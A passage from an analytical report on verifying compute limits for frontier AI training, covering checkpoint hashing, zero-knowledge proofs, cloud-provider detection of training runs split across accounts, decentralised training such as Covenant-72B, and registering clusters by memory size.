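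The record's security depends on a program that runs on the developer's own computer. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code and assume that nobody can copy, alter or imitate it. This may be adequate for a public ranking of research models, but a government with a strong reason to cheat would probably try to break the program. The runs were also small, with overhead measured over 100 million tokens, or about 10^18 FLOP for the largest model, which is around a millionth of the draft treaty's limit.

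Storage is another practical problem, since a full checkpoint for a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 840 GB at high precision. *SciCheck* (2026) reduces this burden by having the developer combine the hashes of many checkpoints into one code and publish it. The verifier then uses a random number generated afterward to choose which segments to repeat, and the developer can delete the other checkpoints. *OVIG* (2026) also requires the developer to commit to checkpoints before learning which intervals the verifier will examine.

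All these methods repeat only a sample of the work. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that they cost little but give statistical assurance rather than cryptographic proof. A zero-knowledge proof could convince a verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it, but the cost has been prohibitive. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that it would make training about 500,000 times as expensive.

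Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can reduce the cost to between 2 and 10 percent of a training budget of $100 million. In their design, the developer publishes hashes of the data, settings and starting weights before training, and hashes of intermediate results during it. Devices on the network separately record hashes of the traffic between servers. When the auditor chooses a step, the developer repeats it and proves that sampled values match all these hashes. Each proof can also update a running total:

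F(t) = F(t − 1) + FLOP in step t, with F(t) ≤ declared limit

This would directly enforce a training threshold on a declared run. A deployable proof of concept would take about three years, according to a June 2026 estimate. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, or training across several data centres. Nobody has proved the backward pass in this way using the chips' own arithmetic, even for a model with a million parameters, and failure to do so could force a redesign.

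Larger tests of verification hardware are under way. Amodo is building a pilot that records network traffic and recalculates work on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results. Verifying training may come later than verifying serving. A reply in the discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* suggests verifying serving first and auditing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready.

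The training demonstrations all start with records the developer chooses to make. Shavit's snapshots would also cover work the developer never mentioned, but only if the chip's firmware takes them whether or not the developer cooperates. This requires secure hardware that operators don't yet have.

### What a fingerprint gives away

A frontier developer's weights are among its most valuable secrets, since anyone who copies them can run the model. A hash of the weights doesn't reveal them, because no one can reconstruct billions of numbers from a few dozen bytes, and guessing them is infeasible.

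A hash can still reveal whether two sets of weights are identical. Someone with a copy of a public model could calculate its hashes and learn that a company is using it. Matching hashes from different chips could show how many copies of a model a site is running. The chip can prevent these comparisons by adding a secret random number to the weights before hashing them. The operator reveals this number only during a check. But then the verifier can't tell from the hashes alone whether a serving chip's weights have stayed the same.

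The greater risk comes from checking the hash, which requires processing the real weights and data. Shavit proposes doing this inside the trusted cluster, which would have no outside connection or permanent storage and would output only whether the record passed. Baker and colleagues add that the operator should supervise everyone who enters, block radio signals, and limit how much information the tests can output. A verifier could still misuse the tests to extract a little information at a time, and a state may refuse to send its best model to any building that a rival helps run.

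With zero-knowledge proofs, the weights could stay where they are. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor would learn the number of layers and the model's approximate size, but not its detailed architecture. They argue that regulators would already have this information.

The snapshots create security and privacy risks. Firmware that can pause a chip and copy its memory would be an attractive target for spies and saboteurs, and the operator would have to protect every stored snapshot because it contains part of the model. If the firmware copied all of a server's HBM, it would also capture the key-value cache, which contains information about customers' conversations. Copying only the weights avoids this if the firmware identifies them correctly.

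Some organizations have tested ways to check AI systems without revealing their contents. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the parties could inspect the code that would handle their data. Baker and colleagues describe the pilot as a test of confidential safety evaluations, which is a much smaller task than replaying a training run.

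*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes another approach, which doesn't examine the model at all. It would check a data centre's work for a property that serving naturally has and frontier training necessarily lacks. If this works, an operator could show, without disclosing confidential information, that it isn't training a frontier model, and could keep serving customers during the checks.

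## Training runs split across accounts and cloud providers

A developer that rents chips can divide a training run among several accounts or cloud companies so that no provider sees a piece large enough to report. The developer may then not need to falsify any readings or records. Researchers call this compute structuring, after a practice in banking. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some people break a large sum into smaller deposits to avoid the report, which is itself a federal crime.

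Splitting a run doesn't remove a developer's legal duties, including the duty to report, because California's SB 53 and the European Commission's guidelines both count the pieces together. But it makes a regulator less likely to notice if the developer doesn't report.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, sort structuring into three classes:

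- **Consecutive pieces.** Each piece starts from the partly trained weights that the previous one produced.
- **Simultaneous pieces.** Different accounts or providers train copies of the model at the same time and exchange updates at intervals.
- **Disguise.** The developer makes training look like other work, such as serving or a climate simulation.

They consider splitting a run into consecutive pieces the simplest and cheapest option, because the training itself hardly changes. Classifiers such as Rahman and Tajdari's try to detect disguised training runs, and a developer could both disguise a run and split it in either way.

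### What cloud providers already record

Seferis and Fist's proposed defence builds on *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which argues that cloud companies should act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, as banks do in the fight against money laundering. The companies would keep records, check what large customers are doing, and cut off those who break the rules. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and reviewed published privacy policies, and found that providers already collect much of the necessary information.

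| Record | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify or change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Very difficult or impossible |
| Power use, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, but probably at a cost in speed |
| Chip activity and memory traffic inside each server | Some do | Yes, but probably at a cost in speed |
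| Code, data and training settings | No | Providers normally can't inspect these |

Billing records are the most useful because they are enough to calculate the maximum computation a customer could have done, even if the customer disguised the work. Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and sometimes charge for it.

Heim and colleagues think a cloud provider could fairly easily detect a training run split among its own data centres, since it can see all of them. Detection is much harder when the run is split among providers that can't see each other's records.

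### What the defence assumes

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host a frontier training run, and that these companies record basic measurements for every job and verify their customers' identities. The companies must also share information about large jobs with one another or with a central body, though they could use customer codes instead of names. Seferis and Fist also assume that the developer wants its model within about 18 months. They count the defence as a success if it forces training to take three years or more, because the rest of the field will have advanced by then.

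More providers may be capable of hosting part of a split run than assumed. At 40 percent utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,500 H100s for 90 days. If the run were split into simultaneous pieces, a provider hosting a tenth of it would need only 3,250 H100s, which more companies can supply.

Better training methods could also shorten the three-year delay. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about two thirds each year. Suppose the defence limits a developer to a speed at which today's run would take three years. If the developer waited a year for methods to improve, the run would need only a third of the computation and would finish after two years in total, including the wait. Seferis and Fist recommend reviewing the thresholds regularly, which would help, but more customers would come under scrutiny each time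 the thresholds were lowered.

### How the detection works

The first of the method's two procedures labels each job. The provider asks the customer what the job is and labels it "training" if the customer says so. Otherwise, the provider compares three figures with thresholds: the total operations the rented chips could perform during the job, the operations per second, and the bandwidth between servers. The label is "training" if all three reach their thresholds, "potentially training" if one or two do, and "non-training" if none do. A customer gains nothing by lying about a large job, because the provider can still identify it from these figures.

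The second procedure examines all of one customer's jobs together:

1. Collect every job that might be training, and consider each interval between the start of the earliest and the end of the latest.
2. For jobs that ran one after another, add up their operations and divide by the time they took.
3. For jobs that ran at the same time, measure how much data they exchanged. If it exceeds a threshold, treat them as one job and add up their operations.
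4. Repeat the calculation for combinations of consecutive and simultaneous jobs.
5. Mark the customer for inspection if

total operations ≥ legal limit, or total operations ÷ time ≥ R

where R is the threshold for operations per second. Taken literally, the procedure tests every possible combination of jobs, and 30 jobs have more than a billion combinations, so a provider would need a shortcut.

The table shows how Seferis and Fist would set the thresholds. The 10^24 figure is theirs, and the other numbers follow from their descriptions.

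| Threshold | How to set it | Example for a legal limit of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in one job | A few orders of magnitude below the legal limit | 10^24 |
| Operations per second (R) | Low enough that a frontier run would take three to four years | 1.1 × 10^18, for three years |
| Bandwidth between servers | Similar to the best current connections between chips | Depends on the hardware |
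| Data exchanged between simultaneous jobs | Model size times number of updates, reduced by a few orders of magnitude | 3,300 TB, for 400 billion parameters and a thousandfold reduction |

Detection relies mostly on the test of operations per second. Any run that would reach the legal limit within three years has to exceed R, so the provider can flag it almost immediately. Dividing a run into consecutive pieces therefore doesn't help the developer much, because each piece runs as fast as the whole would have. Heim and colleagues also recommend tracking both speed and totals for this reason.

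The drawback is that this test would flag many honest customers. At the H100's rated BF16 speed, R corresponds to about 1,070 chips. The test would mark anyone renting more than that for inspection, even if they only served models. That many chips would cost about $33 million at 2025 prices, which many companies that will never train a frontier model could afford. For the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the same calculation gives 107 chips.

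Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections because they think missing a dangerous run would be worse and expect few companies to operate at this scale. With R set this low, though, their procedure mainly produces a list of large customers. An inspector would still have to find out which of them were training, and the memory and power readings discussed earlier could help. Seferis and Fist expect providers to have memory allocation measurements, but neither procedure uses them.

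They also argue that disguise can only add activity to a job, so it can never lower the computation, speed or bandwidth that training needs. This is convincing for computation and speed, because the provider knows which chips the customer rented, but less so for bandwidth, which depends on the training method. Heim and colleagues point out that a customer could choose a less efficient method with a different pattern of activity, although the extra cost might be too high for a run that already costs tens of millions of dollars.

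### Pieces that rarely communicate

To catch parts of a training run that operate at the same time, the provider has to see data moving between them. In ordinary training, copies of the model exchange gradients after every step. For a model with 400 billion parameters, one set of 16-bit gradients is 0.8 TB. Training this model with 10^26 FLOP would process about 42 trillion tokens. At 10 million tokens per step, that is 4.2 million steps, and each copy would send about 3.3 million TB over the run.

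Low-communication training needs much less traffic. Seferis and Fist discuss experiments that reduced it about 500-fold, which would still leave about 6,700 TB in this example. They think a provider would notice that much data leaving a training job, especially at regular intervals. They also doubt that the method would work for frontier models, because the experiments used only four servers with eight chips each and models of up to a billion parameters.

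*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), however, concludes that training methods with infrequent communication make simultaneous splitting significantly more feasible, and that developers could probably mask the pattern of communication. It cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, whose groups of chips exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. A provider that counts the total data exchanged would be less affected by changes in timing. But a 500-fold reduction in traffic would leave only twice the 3,300 TB threshold in the example, so a modest further improvement in training methods could take the traffic below it. Regulators would have to lower the threshold as those methods improved.

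Seferis and Fist identify one case in which their method would fail, which is when the pieces of a training run are trained simultaneously and exchange almost no data. For example, a developer might train the experts in a mixture-of-experts model separately, then combine them with a little fine-tuning. Researchers have done this with small models, but nobody knows whether it would work with frontier models. Detection would be harder still if each piece could be very small. Seferis and Fist suggest that regulators might then need checks built into the chips.

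Their method also can't catch someone who removes the safeguards from a freely available model, because that takes too little computation.

### A run in eleven pieces

If providers had to report any job of 10^25 FLOP or more, a developer training a 400-billion-parameter model with 10^26 FLOP would have to split the run into at least eleven jobs to avoid being reported. Ten equal jobs would each reach the threshold.

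Heim and colleagues use similar arithmetic to argue that a well-chosen threshold can deter structuring. If the threshold is just above the computation used to train current models, and the next generation needs ten times as much, a developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough capacity and avoid suspicion at all of them. But the developer could also open several accounts with one provider under different names, so the argument depends on identity checks.

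On 32,500 H100s, each of eleven equal pieces would take about eight days. Together, those chips are about 30 times as fast as R allows, so the provider would flag the first piece straight away. With 3,250 H100s, each piece would take 82 days and the whole run two and a half years, well beyond the 18 months that Seferis and Fist allow for. The developer would still be using three times as many chips as R allows.

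The developer also has to move the model from one piece to the next. The next job needs only the high-precision weights and Adam's two averages, which make up 12 of the usual 16 bytes per parameter:

400 billion × 12 bytes = 4.8 TB

Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the transfer takes about an hour. Eleven pieces need ten handovers, or 48 TB in all.

Each handover between providers leaves a record at both ends. One provider sees about 4.8 TB of data leave soon after a job finishes, and another sees the same amount arrive shortly before a job starts. Encryption hides the contents but not the size, the time or the internet addresses. Each provider has only its own record, so somebody would have to compare the two.

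These records could be most valuable when a developer has used several names. The second procedure starts with one customer's jobs, so it can't connect accounts that appear to belong to different companies. Matching transfers might connect them, but investigators would have to search for those transfers separately, because all ten handovers total only about 1.5 percent of the 3,300 TB threshold for simultaneous jobs.

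A matching pair of transfers would be a reason to investigate, but it would prove little by itself because companies often move backups and datasets this large. The text for this training run alone would take up roughly 170 TB, at about 4 bytes per token. Ten transfers of similar size, each between the end of one job and the start of another, would be much harder to explain. Investigators should also search for sizes other than 4.8 TB, since a developer who kept Adam's averages in BF16, as DeepSeek did, would transfer 3.2 TB. If the data spent time in a third company's storage, investigators would need that company's records too.

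Memory readings could also help identify a job that continues an earlier one. Such a job would normally load the optimizer's averages from saved data before its first step, whereas in a new job they appear only afterwards, so a monitor that was already running might detect the difference. This would be weak evidence alone, because honest developers also restart jobs from saved data, for example after a hardware failure.

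### Identity, cooperation and trust

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) would make each provider responsible for noticing when one organisation is posing as several customers. Providers would also share information to identify anyone buying small amounts of computing power from different companies. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify much of what they tell a provider, and that AI makes convincing fake documents easier to produce. They suggest borrowing the stricter checks that banks run on high-risk customers, which can include finding out who ultimately owns a company. These checks are expensive but may be practical if few customers need them, although with R as low as 107 chips, many could.

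Sharing records between companies and countries also raises legal problems. Details of training runs are commercially sensitive, and competitors who exchange them may break antitrust law. Privacy rules differ between countries, and a European court has twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report to the government of the customer's country, which might then share some of the information. They also propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. But a country that doubts the risks of AI might stay out and attract business with looser rules, and part of a run hosted there could go unreported.

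Large cloud companies may develop AI themselves or have invested in the developers they serve. Heim and colleagues think this gives the companies and developers unusually strong incentives to submit false reports together, and recommend whistleblower schemes and direct inspections in such cases. When a developer owns its data centre, no independent provider keeps the records, so the method works mainly for rented hardware.

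A provider can itself come under suspicion. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), American officials spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, for suspected chip smuggling. On 23 November, the Commerce Department put it and six other companies on a list that restricts trade with them. The case concerns chip exports, but a regulator tracing a split run would also have difficulty trusting the records of a provider under investigation.

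Seferis and Fist reason from assumptions to their conclusion and have not tested the procedures on real cloud records. They give no detection rate or false-alarm rate. Some cloud companies have published data on the jobs they run, but Seferis and Fist say it doesn't represent frontier training. A trial on past records from two or three large providers would show how many customers the thresholds flag and how often honest transfers look like handovers.

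### Customer checks in December 2026

The United States nearly required some of these checks. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify foreign customers and report any who trained very large models. The department proposed rules in January 2024, but the order was rescinded a year later, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rules as proposed but not enacted. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act makes cloud companies report their customers' training runs.

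A narrower American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide a large amount of computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent company, in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the export rules' measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s.

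Those chips would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. The rule limits computing speed, as R does, so a customer can't get around it by dividing a run into consecutive pieces. The threshold covers a single data centre or a group of "linked" ones that share work. It doesn't appear to add up what a customer rents from unrelated providers, so it offers less protection against a run split into simultaneous pieces.

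The rule also requires identity checks. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including their indirect owners. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead. The restrictions also cover computing power supplied through an intermediary. These checks include much of what Seferis and Fist call for, but they are meant to find customers from particular countries. They would not reveal an American company splitting a run among American providers, and the rule doesn't require anyone to report training.

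The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau previously advised that export rules did not cover renting out computing power. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it clearer authority. In mid-November, NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reported that the bill had passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate.

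Congress may instead settle the question with an updated version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which, according to Lau and colleagues, would permanently ban Chinese remote access to the most advanced chips. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to add that act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass.

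## Small clusters and registration by memory size

When a developer owns its chips, no cloud company has a record of how many it uses. A government register could fill this gap, but it would need a minimum cluster size for registration, and a developer could spread its chips over many clusters below that size. According to Rahman, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues measures a cluster only by its speed and requires registration above 16 H100-equivalents. Rahman's simulation suggests that a determined developer could exceed the legal limits on training without owning any cluster above that threshold. The proposed remedy is to count memory as well as speed.

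### What a limit on speed misses

Some accelerators have far more memory relative to their speed than an H100. A cluster of them can be about as fast as 16 H100s but have more than three times the memory.

The extra memory is useful because clusters linked only by the internet can't easily split one model between them. If each site held different layers, the sites would have to send activations and gradients back and forth for every batch of text. Each site can more simply hold a complete copy, but then the memory at one site limits the size of the model they can train. Rahman estimates that a site just below the speed limit could train a model with up to 240 billion parameters, or about 91 billion if it had only as much memory as 16 H100s.

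### Training over ordinary internet connections

Copies of a model normally exchange gradients after every training step, which is impractical over a home connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that, at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days for each exchange and about 5,000 years for the whole run.

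Low-communication training reduces the number of exchanges. Every site starts with the same weights and trains its own copy on different text for many steps. It then sends the total change in its weights, and the software averages the changes from all M sites:

average change = (1/M) × Σ (starting weights − site's new weights)

A second optimizer treats this average as a gradient and uses it to update the shared weights, and the sites resume training from the new weights. The sites can reduce traffic further by sending only the largest changes, compressing them, and saving the rest for a later exchange.

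However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the average is less useful than an ordinary gradient. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the trend continued, a run on 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a centralised one.

### The largest runs so far

The largest published run of this kind trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 70 participants contributed during the run, with no more than 20 counted in any one round. Participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were training about 94.5 percent of the time. Rahman puts the total compute at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, just under half the draft treaty's limit and about a twentieth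 of the EU's threshold.

The model scored slightly higher than Meta's Llama 2 70B on a broad test of knowledge (67.1 against 65.6 percent) and somewhat lower on several other tests. It was trained on about half as many tokens, though newer and better data may partly explain why it needed fewer, and Lidin and colleagues say the comparison is not fully controlled. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024.

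Covenant-72B shows that the training method works at this scale, but not that it can be done below the treaty's limit. Each participant needed at least eight NVIDIA B200s, which on Rahman's figures are as fast as about 18 H100s, so each would have had to register. The organisers also ran it publicly, coordinating it through a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and paying strangers to join, and a developer trying to hide a run couldn't recruit that way.

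The run also left a pattern that a memory monitor might detect. Before each exchange, the software moved the optimizer's averages off the GPUs and loaded the changes it had saved from earlier rounds, then swapped them back. This happened about every 21 minutes. However, a regulator would need a monitor on the site to see it, and an unregistered site wouldn't have one.

Google has tested a more flexible version at a smaller scale. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), groups of chips train independently, and a central program merges updates from whichever groups are ready. The largest model had 9 billion parameters. In a test with two generations of Google's chips, the slowest groups trailed the fastest by 18 percent before the researchers added further variation. The resulting model was about as good as one trained with a version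 that waited for every group. The paper's figures for more than a million chips come from simulated failures, not real hardware at that scale.

Both features would make enforcement harder. A developer could combine new chips with unregistered old ones, and closing one site would not stop the run.

Several projects have since announced bigger models, but the amount of computation also depends on the number of training tokens. Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports training a 100-billion-parameter model on only 1.1 billion tokens, which by C = 6ND is about a seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's computation. Victor's *Bittensor This Week* mentions a demonstration with 176 billion parameters across four machines. 0G Labs (2026) says that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, but its announcement doesn't give the total computation. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter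 Training Run* (2026) described a plan for a much larger run on the network that produced Covenant-72B. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, from a later project on that network, has 10 billion parameters. As of December 2026, no internet run with published figures appears to have used more computation than Covenant-72B.

Epoch AI found that the computation used in such runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest centralised runs. At that rate, they would pass the EU's threshold around March 2027, a year after Covenant-72B. There has been no larger run since March 2026, so growth may have slowed. Epoch AI thinks much larger runs are technically possible, but doubts that these projects will gather enough chips to catch up with the leading companies this decade.

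Large companies also train across several sites without trying to hide them. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96 percent of the speed of a single site. Each site had about 1,500 GPUs, so any register would include both. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* distinguishes this kind of run, which one organisation coordinates, from a community project with nobody in charge. Rahman's simulated developer is a single organisation, so a regulator who found it would know whom to hold responsible. A community project might have no one to fine or order to stop.

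### Rahman's simulation

Rahman's simulator looks for the cheapest hardware that could complete a run of a given size in 740 days, using home-internet speeds and keeping every site below 16 H100-equivalents. It makes two adjustments:

effective compute = operations performed × efficiency

quality-adjusted compute = effective compute × balance factor

Efficiency covers the losses from exchanging updates less often, compressing them, and averaging model copies that have drifted apart. Drift usually causes the largest loss. The balance factor is necessary because a given amount of computation usually produces the best model at around 20 training tokens per parameter. If memory limits the number of parameters, the developer must use the remaining computation to train on more tokens, with diminishing returns.

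| Effective compute the developer wants | Efficiency | Quality-adjusted compute | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (draft treaty's limit) | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 37% | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1-405B) | 15% | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| 10^26 FLOP (California's threshold) | 39% | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

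At 10^25 FLOP, scattered training costs about three times as much as training in one place. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP raises the cost more than 120-fold but only triples quality-adjusted compute. Efficiency is higher in the last row because the simulation lets sites split a model, but the model is still far too small for the amount of training.

The laws count all operations performed, useful or not. At 37 percent efficiency, the second run would perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations, so a developer could cross the EU's threshold for less than $31 million. The resulting model would be less capable than its FLOP total suggests.

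The time limit has the opposite effect on costs. Rahman takes it from a formula for the longest run worth attempting:

longest run = 1 ÷ (growth of hardware + growth of software + growth of spending)

A run longer than 740 days would be overtaken by one that started later with better chips, better methods or more money. This limit is based on the assumption that a treaty has slowed all three. At current growth rates the formula gives about four and a half months, and finishing that quickly would take more than five times as many chips. The costs given for the EU and Californian thresholds are therefore too low for a developer trying to keep up with today's competitors. Rahman's claim that six months would still be enough to pass the thresholds by a wide margin can't be true of the cheapest options in the table, since all but the first only just reach their targets in 740 days.

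The simulation also extrapolates far beyond its experimental data. Rahman fitted its main efficiency estimates to models with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then extended them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B, which appeared after Rahman had built the first version, supports the assumptions about communication and compression. But it had at most 20 participants, so it provides little evidence about how badly hundreds of copies would drift apart, which is the largest source of uncertainty in the costs.

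Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough good text to avoid repeating any and that every site finishes each round on time. The conclusion that scattered sites could pass 10^24 FLOP seems fairly safe, since that is only about twice the compute used to train Covenant-72B. The figures for 10^26 FLOP are much more speculative.

### Adding a memory limit

Rahman recommends registering any cluster that exceeds either 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB of HBM, the amount in 16 H100s. Because the rule counts installed memory, a regulator would not need to measure how much memory a job was using. An inspector could calculate the total from the number and type of chips, and no software could falsify it.

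The limit of 91 billion parameters per site follows from the memory needed for training:

1,280 GB ÷ 91 billion parameters ≈ 14 bytes per parameter

To train a larger model, the developer would have to split it between sites, which is less efficient and more complicated. If the developer kept to 91 billion parameters, it would have to train the model on more tokens than is worthwhile. At 10^25 FLOP, the model would process about 18 trillion tokens, or 200 per parameter, which is ten times the usual ratio. In one of Rahman's cases, a 91-billion-parameter model given 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute was only as good as a well-proportioned model trained with 5.7 × 10^24.

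Some of this penalty is overstated. Developers often choose to train small models on extra text because a smaller model is cheaper to serve. Rahman accepts that the quality adjustment is too large when the amount of extra text is moderate, but ten times the usual number of tokens is more than a moderate amount.

According to Rahman, the memory limit would raise the cost of a hidden 10^25 FLOP run by about 50 percent, from $31 million to roughly $46 million. The added cost alone would not stop a developer already prepared to pay three times the normal price. The limit would have a larger effect on the number of sites, because the developer would need about five times as many to match the quality possible without it. Each additional site needs a building, an electricity supply, equipment and people, and any of these could expose the developer.

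But the memory limit would do almost nothing to help enforce the draft treaty's own limit of 10^24 FLOP. In Rahman's cheapest way of reaching 10^24 FLOP, every site already has no more than 1,280 GB of memory. A 91-billion-parameter model is close to the right size for that much computation, so the developer loses little by keeping to that size.

The gap is even bigger for fine-tuning. At 40 percent utilisation, 16 H100s could perform 10^23 FLOP, the draft's limit for fine-tuning, in about six months. A developer could do this at a single unregistered site, without low-communication training.

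The 91 billion figure also depends on how the developer trains. The most memory-efficient method would fit up to 320 billion parameters before counting activations, and offloading would allow more. The limit is stricter for mixture-of-experts models, which have to keep every expert in memory. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 9.4 terabytes for training, more than seven times the proposed limit.

### Who would have to register

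Rahman considers the burden on honest owners low because ordinary research machines and standard eight-chip servers with 640 GB would be exempt. The exemption would cover servers with eight H100s, and also those with eight H200s, which have 1,128 GB. But a server with eight B200s would exceed both the memory limit, with 1,536 GB, and the speed limit, at about 18 H100-equivalents.

Registration would therefore apply to a standard server that, according to Cruz, cost about $50 an hour to rent in mid-2026. Many B200 servers are in large data centres that would have to register anyway, so the extra work would fall mainly on universities and smaller companies that own one or two. Even without the memory limit, the speed limit would require these owners to register, because B200s reach both limits at about seven chips.

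The memory limit adds few honest owners to the register. One would be a laboratory that links two servers with eight H200s each, which together are no faster than 16 H100s but have 2,256 GB of memory. Rahman's claim is reasonable if it refers only to the burden of adding memory to the rule, but it would be misleading as a description of the whole register, which already covers a single current server.

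More owners will have to register as chips improve. Five chips with 288 GB each, the amount in NVIDIA's GB300 generation, would exceed the memory limit. A regulator could raise the limit to spare small owners, but that would also allow larger models at unregistered sites. The memory limit exempts machines that use the cheaper memory found in graphics cards, so film studios and gamers would have to register only if their machines exceeded the speed limit.

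### Finding the sites

Rahman rates the memory limit alongside five other measures. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, not test results.

| Measure | Against companies and other private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
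| Whistleblower rewards | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

Caps on internet speed would work if anyone could enforce them. In the simulation, cutting connection speeds to a tenth raised the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But a regulator would have to slow down ordinary households too, since a hidden site could use the same kind of connection. Monitoring traffic is less drastic but would probably reveal little, because the data is encrypted and each site sends less than an average American home connection can carry.

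Dividing chips among more sites doesn't help a developer avoid a register of individual chips, as it can with a register of clusters. Scattered training also needs more chips than centralised training, so the developer would have to keep more of them off the register.

Location checks would help to keep such a register accurate. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

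maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Replies to several servers would narrow the area, but delays in ordinary networks make each estimate less precise. The method could show that a chip had probably left the country. Finding one building in a city would take other evidence, such as purchase records, although Rahman expects the method to lead investigators to individual sites. If many chips stopped replying at once, that would also be a reason to investigate.

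Rahman discusses two related controls. One would make chips stop working unless their owner regularly renewed a licence. The other would allow fast connections only within approved groups of chips. Rahman thinks this second control would block low-communication training, but that seems doubtful because such training was designed to work without fast connections between sites. To block it, the control would also have to restrict slow connections, which would interfere with much ordinary use.

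Chips already in use lack these functions, and manufacturers can't add them later unless the right firmware is already installed. Older chips will remain useful for years, and Google's experiments suggest that developers could use them alongside newer ones.

**Whistleblower rewards.** More sites usually mean more people who might report the run. If each person has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 39 percent for a staff of 50 and 92 percent for a staff of 250. A memory limit that forced the developer to use five times as many sites could therefore make a report much more likely. The real increase would probably be smaller, because people at one site may talk each other out of reporting, and technicians may not know what the machines they maintain are being used for.

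The American model for such rewards is a Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Under California's SB 53, whose maximum penalty is $1 million, the same percentages would yield at most $100,000 to $300,000, and an engineer might hesitate to risk a career for that. Rewards would probably be least effective against a state, because informants there could face prison or worse.

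The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people for reporting violations of chip export rules and let them report anonymously. It could help find smuggled chips, but it doesn't cover unreported training runs. Rahman proposes a parallel programme for those runs.

**Inspections.** Rahman cites as a precedent the short-notice inspections, 18 a year, that the United States and Russia made of each other's nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022. Inspectors looking for scattered training would first need a reason to suspect a particular building. One site could lead them to others, but the rest of the run could continue while they investigated. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting all suspected sites at the same time. That would be practical for a few dozen sites, but a scattered run of 10^26 FLOP would use thousands.

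Investigators could also search financial records for the hardware purchases. In a simulation, the AI hardware needed to match Llama 3.1-405B's training compute cost $441 million. A private company would struggle to hide that much spending, and it would also have to pay for buildings, electricity and staff.

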